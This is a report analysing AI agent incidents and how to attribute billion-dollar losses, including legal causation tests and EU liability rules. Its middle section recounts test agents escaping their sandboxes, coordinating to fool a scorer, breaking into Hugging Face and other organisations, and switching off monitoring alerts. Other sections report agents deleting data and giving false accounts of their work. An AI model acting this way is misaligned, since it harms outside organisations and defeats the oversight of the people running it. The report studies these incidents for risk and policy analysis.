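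The mistaken 85% discount at the consumer electronics company described by Entrepreneur may also have cost more than the accounting agent's bill. If the device normally sold for $1,000 and the company honoured 700 orders, it gave up about $600,000, nearly all of it as a transfer to the buyers.

Attackers have run up bigger AI bills than the accounting agent did. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the AI models there. In one case, they made more than 500,000 calls to the models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. People intended the harm, so the case fails the autonomy test, but it shows how large a bill can become before anyone cuts off access.

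| Case | Approximate gross loss | Increase needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | 20,000 times |
| Mistaken discount, on the assumptions above | $600,000 | 1,700 times |
| Stolen AI access | $1 million | 1,000 times |
| Swedish television season, on the assumptions above | $30 million | 33 times |
| Knight Capital, which involved no AI system | $460 million | about 2 times |

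The table is incomplete, and companies have little reason to publish what their agents' mistakes cost. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, the researchers examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. They found real damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which data was deleted.

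Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Cyera sells software for protecting data from such accidents, and its estimate holds only if people read each request before approving it. But the agents in its study almost always ran dangerous commands without asking, so an obvious safeguard was missing.

### How the same error could cost a billion

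At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent would have needed 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to spend $1 billion, and somebody would have noticed the bills long before then.

Slow detection could still make an incident much larger. On AWS, the activity log records an agent's command within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). A company that monitors only its spending could therefore miss a runaway agent for a day. At the accounting agent's rate, that day would cost $1.2 million, so more than 800 companies would have to suffer the same failure for total losses to reach $1 billion.

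Errors in data can go unnoticed for longer than a large bill. Suppose an agent with access to a company's accounts fills gaps in them with plausible but wrong figures. Staff might use those figures for months while each new backup copies the mistakes, and the last correct copy might be gone by the time anyone notices.

**Loss of backups.** Replit's customer and PocketOS got their data back, and Mastiff still had its raw footage. If no copy survives, the cost depends on how hard the records are to reconstruct. If a bank lost the accounts of 10 million customers and had to spend $100 on each to establish the correct balance, the work would cost $1 billion. A bank normally keeps several copies, so an agent would have to delete all of them to cause this loss. At PocketOS, a single token was enough to delete both the database and its backups. A copy outside the agent's permissions would survive,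 as Maersk's offline backup in Ghana did.

If 20,000 companies running the same agent each lost $50,000, the total would be $1 billion. Thousands of companies can use the same model, but they give it different tasks and permissions, so a mistake at one won't necessarily happen at the others. To count as one incident, the failures would also need a common trigger, such as a faulty update that made every copy of an agent misread the same kind of record. The 65 deletions in Cyera's study are therefore separate events, unless some shared a trigger.

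An AI company that updated all its customers' agents at once would run the same risk as CrowdStrike did. A staged rollout would reduce that risk, provided any fault appeared quickly.

The most plausible way for one agent to cause a billion-dollar loss is to disable a shared cloud or payment service, because this takes only one mistake in one place. Amazon's Kiro agent interrupted a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours, but customers could manage without it for that long. A more serious AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat, the game Fortnite and the payment app Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An agent with enough permissions could cause a similar failure by deleting something that many other services need.

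Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost each affected large company an average of $44 million. At that rate, a cloud failure that hit 23 such companies would cost about $1 billion. But a cloud provider might restore its service more quickly, because nobody would have to repair customers' computers one by one.

A payment service could also stop a lot of business at once, but the loss would be smaller than the amount of money it handles. If customers later made 90% of the blocked purchases, an outage would have to block at least $10 billion of purchases to cause $1 billion in lost sales. Most of that loss would fall on shops that had never used the agent and could not switch it off.

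## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems. These are the clearest cases so far of an AI system doing something harmful that no person approved. But no known loss comes near $1 billion, and nearly all of the published cost is what OpenAI spent investigating its own agents.

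### How OpenAI set up the test

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments that should have had no connection to the internet or to one another, but they could all install software through a shared service.

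According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, staff ran the tests without the safeguards that stop customers from using the models for hacking, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability. They had trained the model that did most of the damage, an internal research prototype, to persist with hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. They also let some agents reason about a task for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow.

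Another important condition, which was accidental, was that some of the tasks were probably impossible because the weakness in question offered no way in. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed once they began to communicate. An agent with an impossible task still had plenty of time after it ran out of legitimate approaches.

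### From the first notes to the break-in

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents that cannot reach the files they need start leaving notes for one another in the shared software service |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet; an OpenAI team sees some of the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
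| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the service; staff discover the takeover, shut the service down and start closing the gaps |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents find another way onto the internet and set up a new message board |
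| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents cooperated. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July. About 1,200 of these used the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent organised much of the work that led up to the attack, and gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

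At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands in 41 parts of the live system that processes datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and other credentials. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first getting in. One agent also drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the live service.

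### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not rely on it, because they assumed the automated scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with the record.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

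OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking online for the solutions. The outside investigators' account has more direct support because they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning as well as the messages. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They left most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agent under test had falsified small parts of the record.

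The disagreement does not matter for the working definition, because harm was not the aim in either account. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The attack did not come from a misunderstanding of the task either, since agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its scope and joined in anyway.

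### When people noticed

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI.

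According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's staff had already missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company says the incident managers did not understand in early July how significant the message board was. It also accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The decision of 27 June is the closest any person came to approving what the agents did. The staff on call knew that agents had turned the shared service into a message board and were using it to reach other parts of the network, and they let the run continue. But they approved only a test. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later, and the agents got out by a different route after OpenAI had closed the earlier one.

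### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its models had used weak passwords and other basic techniques to compromise the systems of three real organisations, SBS News reported.

These cases differ from the one at Hugging Face, as a manager at the security company Forescout explains in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them. In other tests, including Anthropic's three cases, a configuration error had left a route to the internet open, and the testers had told the models that they were working inside a simulation.

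The incidents in misconfigured tests still meet the autonomy criterion, since nobody approved an attack on a real organisation. But they are weaker evidence that AI agents will exceed their limits, because Anthropic's staff had asked the models to attack a pretend target and mistakenly connected them to real ones. An employee given the same instructions and false assurance might have done the same.

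Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that a Google Gemini model also left its test environment and reached a real system. Cross counts that case together with Anthropic's, which makes it hard to tell how many companies each developer's models entered. The article is therefore weak evidence for a separate breach.

### Medicare, bushfire records and more than 100 notices

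OpenAI then searched its records month by month for other cases. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). According to elbalad.news' *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, OpenAI also sends a notice if its agents' activity may have exposed a weakness, even when it isn't sure that they saw anything sensitive, so a notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in. The break-in at Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

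Six of the notices concerned Australian government websites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed that in June its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI had discovered the access only on 29 September.

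Some of these cases probably involved poor configuration too. OpenAI said models had sometimes used internet access in unintended ways or "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", Reuters reported.

Until 2026 an incident like these could easily have stayed private. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI agents used an outside wiki without permission in an earlier case, and the company treated this as a research finding rather than a security breach. OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour as a subject for research publications. Other developers may have similar cases in their research files.

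In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That number is an allegation in a dispute, and it may differ from OpenAI's count of organisations because one incident can affect several. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents also got into four other services.

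The cases in either count do not make up a single event, because they happened in different training runs and tests over several months. They had weak isolation in common, but that is a standing defect rather than an event. The Hugging Face attack passes the event test on its own, because it was one chain of events that began with the tests OpenAI launched after 7 July.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's admission in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This did not involve entering anyone else's systems, but it matters here because a monitoring tool produced the alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents in July.

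### What the incidents cost

OpenAI said in a blog post published in the week of 28 September that its review of about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records cost more than $500,000 a day. This is the figure people quote most often. The Guardian reported it on 3 October, and Bot Mutiny and other sites repeated it. At $500,000 a day, the review would take 2,000 days, or nearly five and a half years, to cost $1 billion.

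An earlier estimate supports the figure. OpenAI said in early August that it had spent 3 million hours of GPU time on the investigation (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, and probably about $7 million. OpenAI had discovered its agents' role 16 days earlier, so the average was $250,000 to $940,000 a day.

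| Cost | Amount | Does it count towards the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investigation, to early August | $4 million to $15 million | Yes, as incident response |
| OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity | Over $500,000 a day | Only the part about Hugging Face |
| Computing for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues | About $400,000 at OpenAI's prices | Yes, apart from OpenAI's profit margin |
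| OpenAI engineers moved to security work | Unknown | Mostly not, since it protects against future incidents |
| Hugging Face's investigation and repairs | Unknown | Yes |

The first two rows overlap, so adding them would count some of the work twice. The engineers in the fourth row were about a quarter of those who run OpenAI's production systems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report.

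Most of the known money was spent on finding out what had happened, so it does not measure harm to the organisations that the agents entered. The Hugging Face attack prompted a search of 50 petabytes for other incidents, but the cost of that search is not a cost of the attack. Forlini adds that OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, because it could have taken the computing time from its research budget, which would have delayed research instead. One of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

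Even under generous assumptions, the total is far below the $1 billion threshold. If OpenAI had spent $500,000 every day from 20 July until California sued it on 16 November, all of it related to Hugging Face, it would have spent about $60 million. If 500 people at Hugging Face had worked only on the incident for six months, at $20,000 a month each, that would add $60 million. The sum, about $120 million, is roughly an eighth of the threshold. It leaves out the value of the code and data that the agents copied, which is hard to price.

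The loss stayed small largely because destroying data would not have helped the agents with the scorer. They might have used their access to do much more damage if that had served their purpose. Forlini raises the possibility of similar agents getting into a bank or a hospital. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. These warnings concern future incidents and don't add to the losses from this one. The incident would not qualify under SB 53 either, because the escape fits the law's clause on evading a developer's control but the damage is too small.

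### The argument that people caused it

Some people object to calling the agents rogue. An expert named Webb told SBS News that the system had not decided to attack anyone: "It was told to do it, and it did it" (SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*). In his view, OpenAI's mistake was thinking it had put the system in a box it could not escape.

Webb is right about the box, but he oversimplifies the instructions. OpenAI told the agents to exploit specific pieces of test software. Hugging Face was not among the targets, and this was stated in the agents' own reasoning.

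California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

People at OpenAI chose hacking as the goal, removed the safeguards, trained the main model to be persistent and gave the agents a shared service. They saw agents reach the internet in May, let a compromised test continue in June and restarted testing in July. According to Mediafax, five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board, including weak vetting of some software tools. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini he was not sure why any leading developer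 wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs.

OpenAI's experiments also support the state's case. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked its infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and software that accompany its public products could make these attacks more than 100 times less frequent. If that result is correct, the models' behavior depended heavily on a setup that people had chosen, and the same models might not have entered Hugging Face's systems under different instructions. However, OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe.

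OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Within days it named four outside organisations, including METR, that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Any profits it gave up would be a transfer, so even a very large award would not bring the incident closer to the threshold.

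OpenAI and California disagree more about blame than about the facts. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", while California describes a predictable result of OpenAI's decisions. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI's staff, like the manufacturer's purchasing manager, may deserve blame for an action they did not approve. The attack on Hugging Face therefore passes the autonomy test even if California proves everything it alleges.

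It also passes the cause test. Nearly all the choices in California's complaint came before the attack, as Boeing's design decisions came before the 737 MAX crashes, so they do not break the causal chain between the agents' actions and the damage. The slow detection afterwards let the agents keep their access for longer but does not explain the break-in.

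## How to divide a loss between the system and the people around it

OpenAI's agents and the people who tested them in a poorly isolated environment both caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Most cases involving AI agents have this mix of causes, which matters little when the losses are small. When a loss is one or two billion dollars, the choice of causation rule can decide whether the AI system's share reaches the billion-dollar threshold.

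An invented case shows how. A shipping company asks an AI agent to tidy its records, and three things go wrong:

- The agent's error (A): it mistakes live records for duplicates and deletes them.
- Excessive permissions (P): the company gave the agent access to every regional database, although it needed only one.
- Missing backups (B): the company had let its backups lapse.

Together they cost $1.6 billion, all of it direct and net loss. The company can rebuild one region's records from the other regions' copies, so missing backups add nothing to the loss unless the agent can reach every database.

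| What goes wrong | Loss |
|---|---|
| Agent's error alone | $0.1 billion |
| Agent's error and excessive permissions | $0.4 billion |
| Agent's error and missing backups | $0.1 billion |
| All three | $1.6 billion |
| Anything without the agent's error | Nothing |

### What the but-for test lets in

The but-for test measures how much smaller the loss would have been without one factor, taking each factor in turn. Without the agent's error, the whole $1.6 billion loss would have been avoided. Narrower permissions would have saved $1.5 billion, and working backups $1.2 billion. Each factor therefore passes a billion-dollar but-for test on its own. The savings add up to $4.3 billion, which is more than the total loss, so they can't be shares of it.

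Courts still start with this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in criminal and injury law in the English-speaking world, but also describes its faults, including that it counts too many things as causes. Oxygen in the air over England and Henry VIII's obesity were both probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few people would call either a cause. In the shipping case, the test would also count the salesperson who sold the company its agent as a cause.

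The method is also vague, because anyone who removes a factor has to decide what would have replaced it. If the agent had done the job correctly, the company would have lost nothing. But without an agent, the company might have given the job to an employee, who could also have deleted the wrong files. If one employee in ten would have made the same mistake, with the same consequences, using the agent added $1.44 billion to the expected loss, not $1.6 billion.

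The comparison can also be impossible to prove. In the encyclopedia's example, a crew member drowns after somebody has destroyed the boat's life preserver, and nobody can know whether the rest of the crew would have thrown it in time or far enough. Similarly, the $1.2 billion saving from backups assumes that the backups would have worked, and companies sometimes don't discover that a backup is unusable until they need it.

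### When either of two causes would have been enough

The but-for test also leaves out some obvious causes. Suppose the agent and an engineer send the same delete command at the same moment, and either command alone would have destroyed the data. The data would have been lost even if one of them had not sent the command, so under the but-for test neither of them caused the loss.

Some legal theorists therefore use the test of a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without it, even if another sufficient set was also present. The agent's command and the missing backups make up one such set, and the engineer's command and the missing backups make up another, so both commands are causes. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* cites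 a 1985 article by Richard Wright for the test, along with earlier work by H.L.A. Hart, A.M. Honoré and J.L. Mackie.

If the agent's command had arrived a second earlier, only the agent would have caused the loss, because the data would already have been gone when the engineer's command ran. The but-for test would still fail to identify the agent as the cause, since without the agent's command, the engineer's would have deleted the data a second later.

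In the original shipping case, the NESS test gives the same answer as the but-for test, because all three factors were necessary for the full $1.6 billion. NESS corrects the but-for test in unusual cases but doesn't shorten the list of causes in ordinary ones. The working definition uses the but-for test, so it would miss an incident in which a person was about to make the same mistake as the agent. Using NESS in such cases would fix that.

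A loss is harder to divide when two safeguards were missing. Suppose a supplier's alarm was broken and the customer had nobody on duty to hear it. Neither repairing the alarm nor hiring a night shift would alone have prevented the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts mostly hold nobody liable when two failures to act would each have been enough to cause the harm, although they do impose liability when the two causes are actions. The supplier and the customer could therefore each escape liability by pointing to the other's failure.

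### Foreseeability and later choices

Because so many factors pass these tests, the law also requires proximate, or legal, cause, which has no single agreed definition. Under one common definition, the person must have been able to foresee that their action would cause the harm. The shipping company's manager could easily have foreseen that an agent with access to every database might delete the wrong records, especially after Cyera had counted 65 cases of deleted data. The salesperson's action probably would not count as a proximate cause under this definition.

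Under a related test, carelessness is the legal cause of a harm only if the risk of that kind of harm made the action careless. The encyclopedia's example is a person who drops a can of nitroglycerin. Dropping it is careless because it might explode, but instead it cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death. The carelessness is therefore not the legal cause of his death. The shipping company's carelessness meets the test, because the danger of broad permissions is that an agent will damage data it doesn't need to touch.

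Both tests examine what people knew or should have known, so they help decide who is liable but not whether an action was autonomous. For example, a company may be able to foresee that an agent will delete something even if no one at the company approved a deletion.

A later human choice can also break the chain of causation, but only if the person acts independently of the original act and contributes significantly to the harm. The choice must be free, which rules out acts done under threat, from necessity or from legal duty. The person must also be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm but sometimes by being reckless. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, which is another reason the mistakes of the 737 MAX pilots and Knight Capital's staff don't break the chain.

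The working definition excludes more losses than this doctrine does. A board that closes a division after an agent's error has usually done nothing wrong, so its decision would not break the chain of causation, although a court might still find the closure too remote from the error. The working definition leaves out the cost of the closure because it covers only the loss from the system's action, whereas a court is deciding who should pay.

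Neither human failing in the shipping case could break the chain of causation, because both came before the agent's error. The agent's error doesn't break the chain between the company's carelessness and the loss either, because under this doctrine only a responsible person can do that. A court can therefore trace the loss past an AI agent to the people who deployed it.

### Dividing the loss by share

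When several people's actions were all necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for the whole of it. When courts do divide a loss, they may consider both how strongly each action contributed and how much each person was at fault. The percentages in the Florida Tesla verdict, for example, were based on fault.

The Shapley value is a way to divide the loss by contribution alone. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed it in 1953 to divide the gains when people cooperate, and it works for losses too. It imagines the factors arriving one at a time and charges each with the loss it adds to what is already there. Because the amount depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order:

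Share of a factor = average over all orders of (loss once the factor has arrived − loss just before it arrived)

Three factors can arrive in six orders. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Order of arrival | Agent's error (A) | Permissions (P) | Backups (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, P, B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A, B, P | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| P, A, B | 0 + 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| P, B, A | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
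| B, A, P | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B, P, A | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Each row adds up to $1.6 billion, and so do the averages. The agent's error has the largest share, $0.65 billion, because nothing is lost without it, but that is well below the $1 billion threshold. A loss divided in the same proportions would have to total about $2.5 billion for the agent's share to reach the threshold.

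The method gives equal shares to factors that contribute equally, and nothing to a factor that never adds to the loss. But the result depends on which factors someone chooses to include.

| Method | Loss assigned to the agent's error |
|---|---|
| But-for test | $1.6 billion |
| Actual order of events, with the agent's error last | $1.6 billion |
| Shapley value, counting permissions and backups as one factor | $0.85 billion |
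| Shapley value, counting them separately | $0.65 billion |
| Shapley value, adding a fourth factor: nobody was on duty to stop the agent | $0.45 billion |
| The agent's error with no other failings | $0.1 billion |

The fourth factor assumes that a person on duty would have prevented the whole loss. The agent does the same thing in every row, and the company is equally careless in every row but the last. The agent's share falls from $0.85 billion to $0.45 billion only because the investigator lists more human failings. In an extreme case, if a $10 billion loss had 11 factors and removing any one of them would have prevented the whole loss, the agent's share would be about $0.9 billion.

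The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to divide the cost of a loss but a poor way to decide whether a billion-dollar incident has happened. The but-for test has the opposite bias, since it attributes $1.6 billion to the agent for an error that would have cost a careful company $0.1 billion. Judging how dangerous the agent is requires both figures.

### Is anyone responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm that learning machines do. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can control it or predict its behaviour. If a machine learns its behaviour after leaving the factory, its maker and operator may be unable to do either. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

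In the shipping case, plenty of people are to blame, because the company was careless with both permissions and backups. But if it had managed both properly, the agent's error would still have cost $0.1 billion. If nobody could have predicted the error, only that $0.1 billion falls into Matthias's gap, not the other $1.5 billion.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's point is that the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

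Elish's argument applies to any company that has one technician watch dozens of agents at night. The technician can't check everything but will be the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. The argument is also a reason to be cautious when a company attributes an outage to its staff, as Amazon did in the Kiro case.

Others reply that deploying a system is a human choice. Deborah Johnson (2015), a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility for the machines they build. Lawyers advising companies take a similar view. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that a company can't avoid liability by pointing to the technology's "autonomy", and will have to explain the decisions that gave the system its goal, access and freedom to act.

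This reply is convincing about who should be held responsible for the harm. A company that profits from an agent can reasonably be made to pay for the agent's errors, even if the company was not careless. But the action was still the agent's, not a human's, because deploying a system is not the same as approving what it does.

It is also harder to apply when responsibility is spread out. National Law Review notes that a developer, an evaluation company and a customer may each control a different part of one AI system. Each could make a defensible choice, and the combination could still be dangerous.

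### Does anything survive a negligence exclusion?

Some forecasting questions exclude incidents caused by human negligence. Whether any incident could then qualify depends on how much care counts as enough.

American law has a well-known formula for this from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the shipping company had a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1.6 billion, and working backups would have prevented $1.2 billion of that loss. The backups would then have been worth $1.2 million a year, so the company was negligent by this formula if they would have cost $1 million a year. A company with the same chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of only $50 a year and could reasonably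 do without backups.

The larger the possible loss, the more precautions people must take to avoid being negligent. The exclusion for negligence is therefore most likely to rule out the most expensive incidents, so it is poorly suited to a billion-dollar threshold.

Few of the real cases would count if we excluded every loss that human error contributed to. PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could use it. The company with the $50,000 bill had no effective spending limit, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service. The Cruise crash is perhaps the best candidate, because nobody had time to intervene once the car began to drag the woman. But a critic could blame the engineers for the mislabelled map, or for letting the car move after a collision without checking underneath.

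A narrower exclusion would rule out an incident only if reasonable care would have prevented the loss. Suppose a bank limits its agent's permissions, keeps offline backups and checks a sample of the agent's work every day. The checks miss the agent's plausible errors until every backup contains them, and correcting the accounts costs $1.2 billion. The bank took reasonable care, so the incident qualifies. With hindsight, though, somebody will say the bank should have checked a larger sample.

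A Yes is still possible under this exclusion, but the answer would often depend on how strictly one person judged the bank. The exclusion also departs from the usual legal rule, under which ordinary carelessness does not break the chain of causation. A better exclusion would apply only when people knew about the particular fault and let the system keep running. It would still rule out losses from standing defects that managers ignored, without ruling out losses at every company that could have been more careful.

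### Missing records and interested witnesses

Applying any of these rules requires evidence about what the agent did and what would have happened otherwise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the necessary records into technical and organisational ones. Technical records cover what users asked for, what the agent did and how its task or permissions changed. Organisational records cover design decisions, safeguards and who approved what. In the shipping case, technical records would show the deletion, and organisational records would show who had granted the permissions and let the backups lapse.

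Companies often lack both. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace an incident, and that tracing is especially difficult when several agents work together. Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring tools, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Even perfect logs would record only what happened, so the $0.4 billion that the shipping company would have lost with working backups is an estimate. If the true figure were $0.7 billion, working backups would have saved only $0.9 billion, and their absence would no longer pass the billion-dollar but-for test.

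The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, as the false account from Replit's agent showed. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should still treat an agent's stated reason as a lead to check against the logs.

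The wording of reporting forms can also influence how a loss is divided. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which directs attention away from the people around it. The OECD's form includes a question about whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has separate categories for human error and for relying too much on the system.

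The people who fill in such forms usually have money at stake. A company that sells AI agents benefits if the customer's settings are blamed, while the customer may be able to recover its loss from the seller if the agent was defective. A manager who approved the agent's permissions would also prefer to blame the agent. Public companies have to discuss AI risks in their official filings, but Alfi and Cone found that they tend to use generic language and disclose little about how often incidents happen or how serious they are.

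Insurance can reverse these incentives. Stewarts notes that cover for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the company that operates the agent. An operator with such a policy may be better off if an employee made a mistake than if the agent acted entirely on its own. It is therefore hard to judge a company's statement about the cause of an incident without knowing the terms of its contracts and insurance.

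### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

National governments had until 9 December to write the directive into their own law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

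Under the directive, if two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from either one, regardless of how much of the damage each caused. An outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, but a court may reduce it if the victim was at fault.

Suppose an agent deletes the family photos of 10 million users of an online storage service, and each loses $100. Their claims total $1 billion. If the agent was defective, its developer could have to pay the full amount even if the storage service gave the agent excessive permissions. A court might reduce the payment, but only if it considered the users at fault for not keeping copies.

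Under the rules, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant records once the victim has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption in either case. Germany also lets courts order disclosure from outsiders such as software suppliers, according to A&O Shearman.

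The shipping company could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so none of the $1.6 billion would be covered. The directive also does little for a customer whose agent loses money without injuring anyone or damaging property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent, and that the directive does not cover money lost this way.

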